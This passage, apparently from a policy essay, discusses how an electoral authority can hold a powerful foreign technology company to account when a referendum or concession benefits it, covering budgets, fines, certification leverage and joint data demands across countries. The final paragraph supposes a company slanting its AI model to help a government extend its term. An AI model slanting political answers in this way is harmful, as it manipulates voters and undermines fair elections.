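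Constitutional protection for the authority is most useful when a government has to hold a referendum because it lacks the votes to amend the constitution in parliament. Turkey's government was in this position in 2017. A government with enough seats could abolish all of these rules before calling the vote, but it may not need a referendum. The proposal must not change the authority's powers before the authority has certified the result.

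### A company stronger than its regulator

Suppose instead that the beneficiary is a foreign technology company with annual revenue of 100 billion dollars, and the vote is on giving it a 20-year concession to run public services. The electoral authority has a budget of 20 million dollars and can fine the company at most 10 million, which is about 53 minutes of the company's revenue.

Most protections for commissioners do not prevent an AI company from influencing the authority, because the company doesn't need to appoint or dismiss them. It can hire away the authority's only two AI specialists, challenge every order in court, or remind the government that hospitals use its software. A levy on AI companies might also make the authority dependent on one firm if that firm paid most of it. Parliament could avoid this by guaranteeing the audit budget and using the levy to recover the cost.

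The authority does control certification, which the company needs before it can earn anything from the concession. If the concession would earn 300 million dollars a year, each month without certification costs the company 25 million, more than twice the maximum fine. A rule that the concession cannot begin until auditors have seen the logs would give the company a commercial reason to produce them, even if no court in the country could seize its servers.

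The authority loses that leverage when the company is not the declared beneficiary. For example, a company might slant its assistant to help the government extend its term, hoping for a contract later. If the authority withheld the extension whenever a company refused to produce records, any company could veto it. The authority would need evidence that the company and the government had worked together, but that evidence may be in the records the company refuses to hand over. A small country would do better to demand the records jointly with other countries, because the company can do without one market of 10 million voters, but not ten or twenty. The European Commission's power to demand data from the largest platforms already works on that principle.
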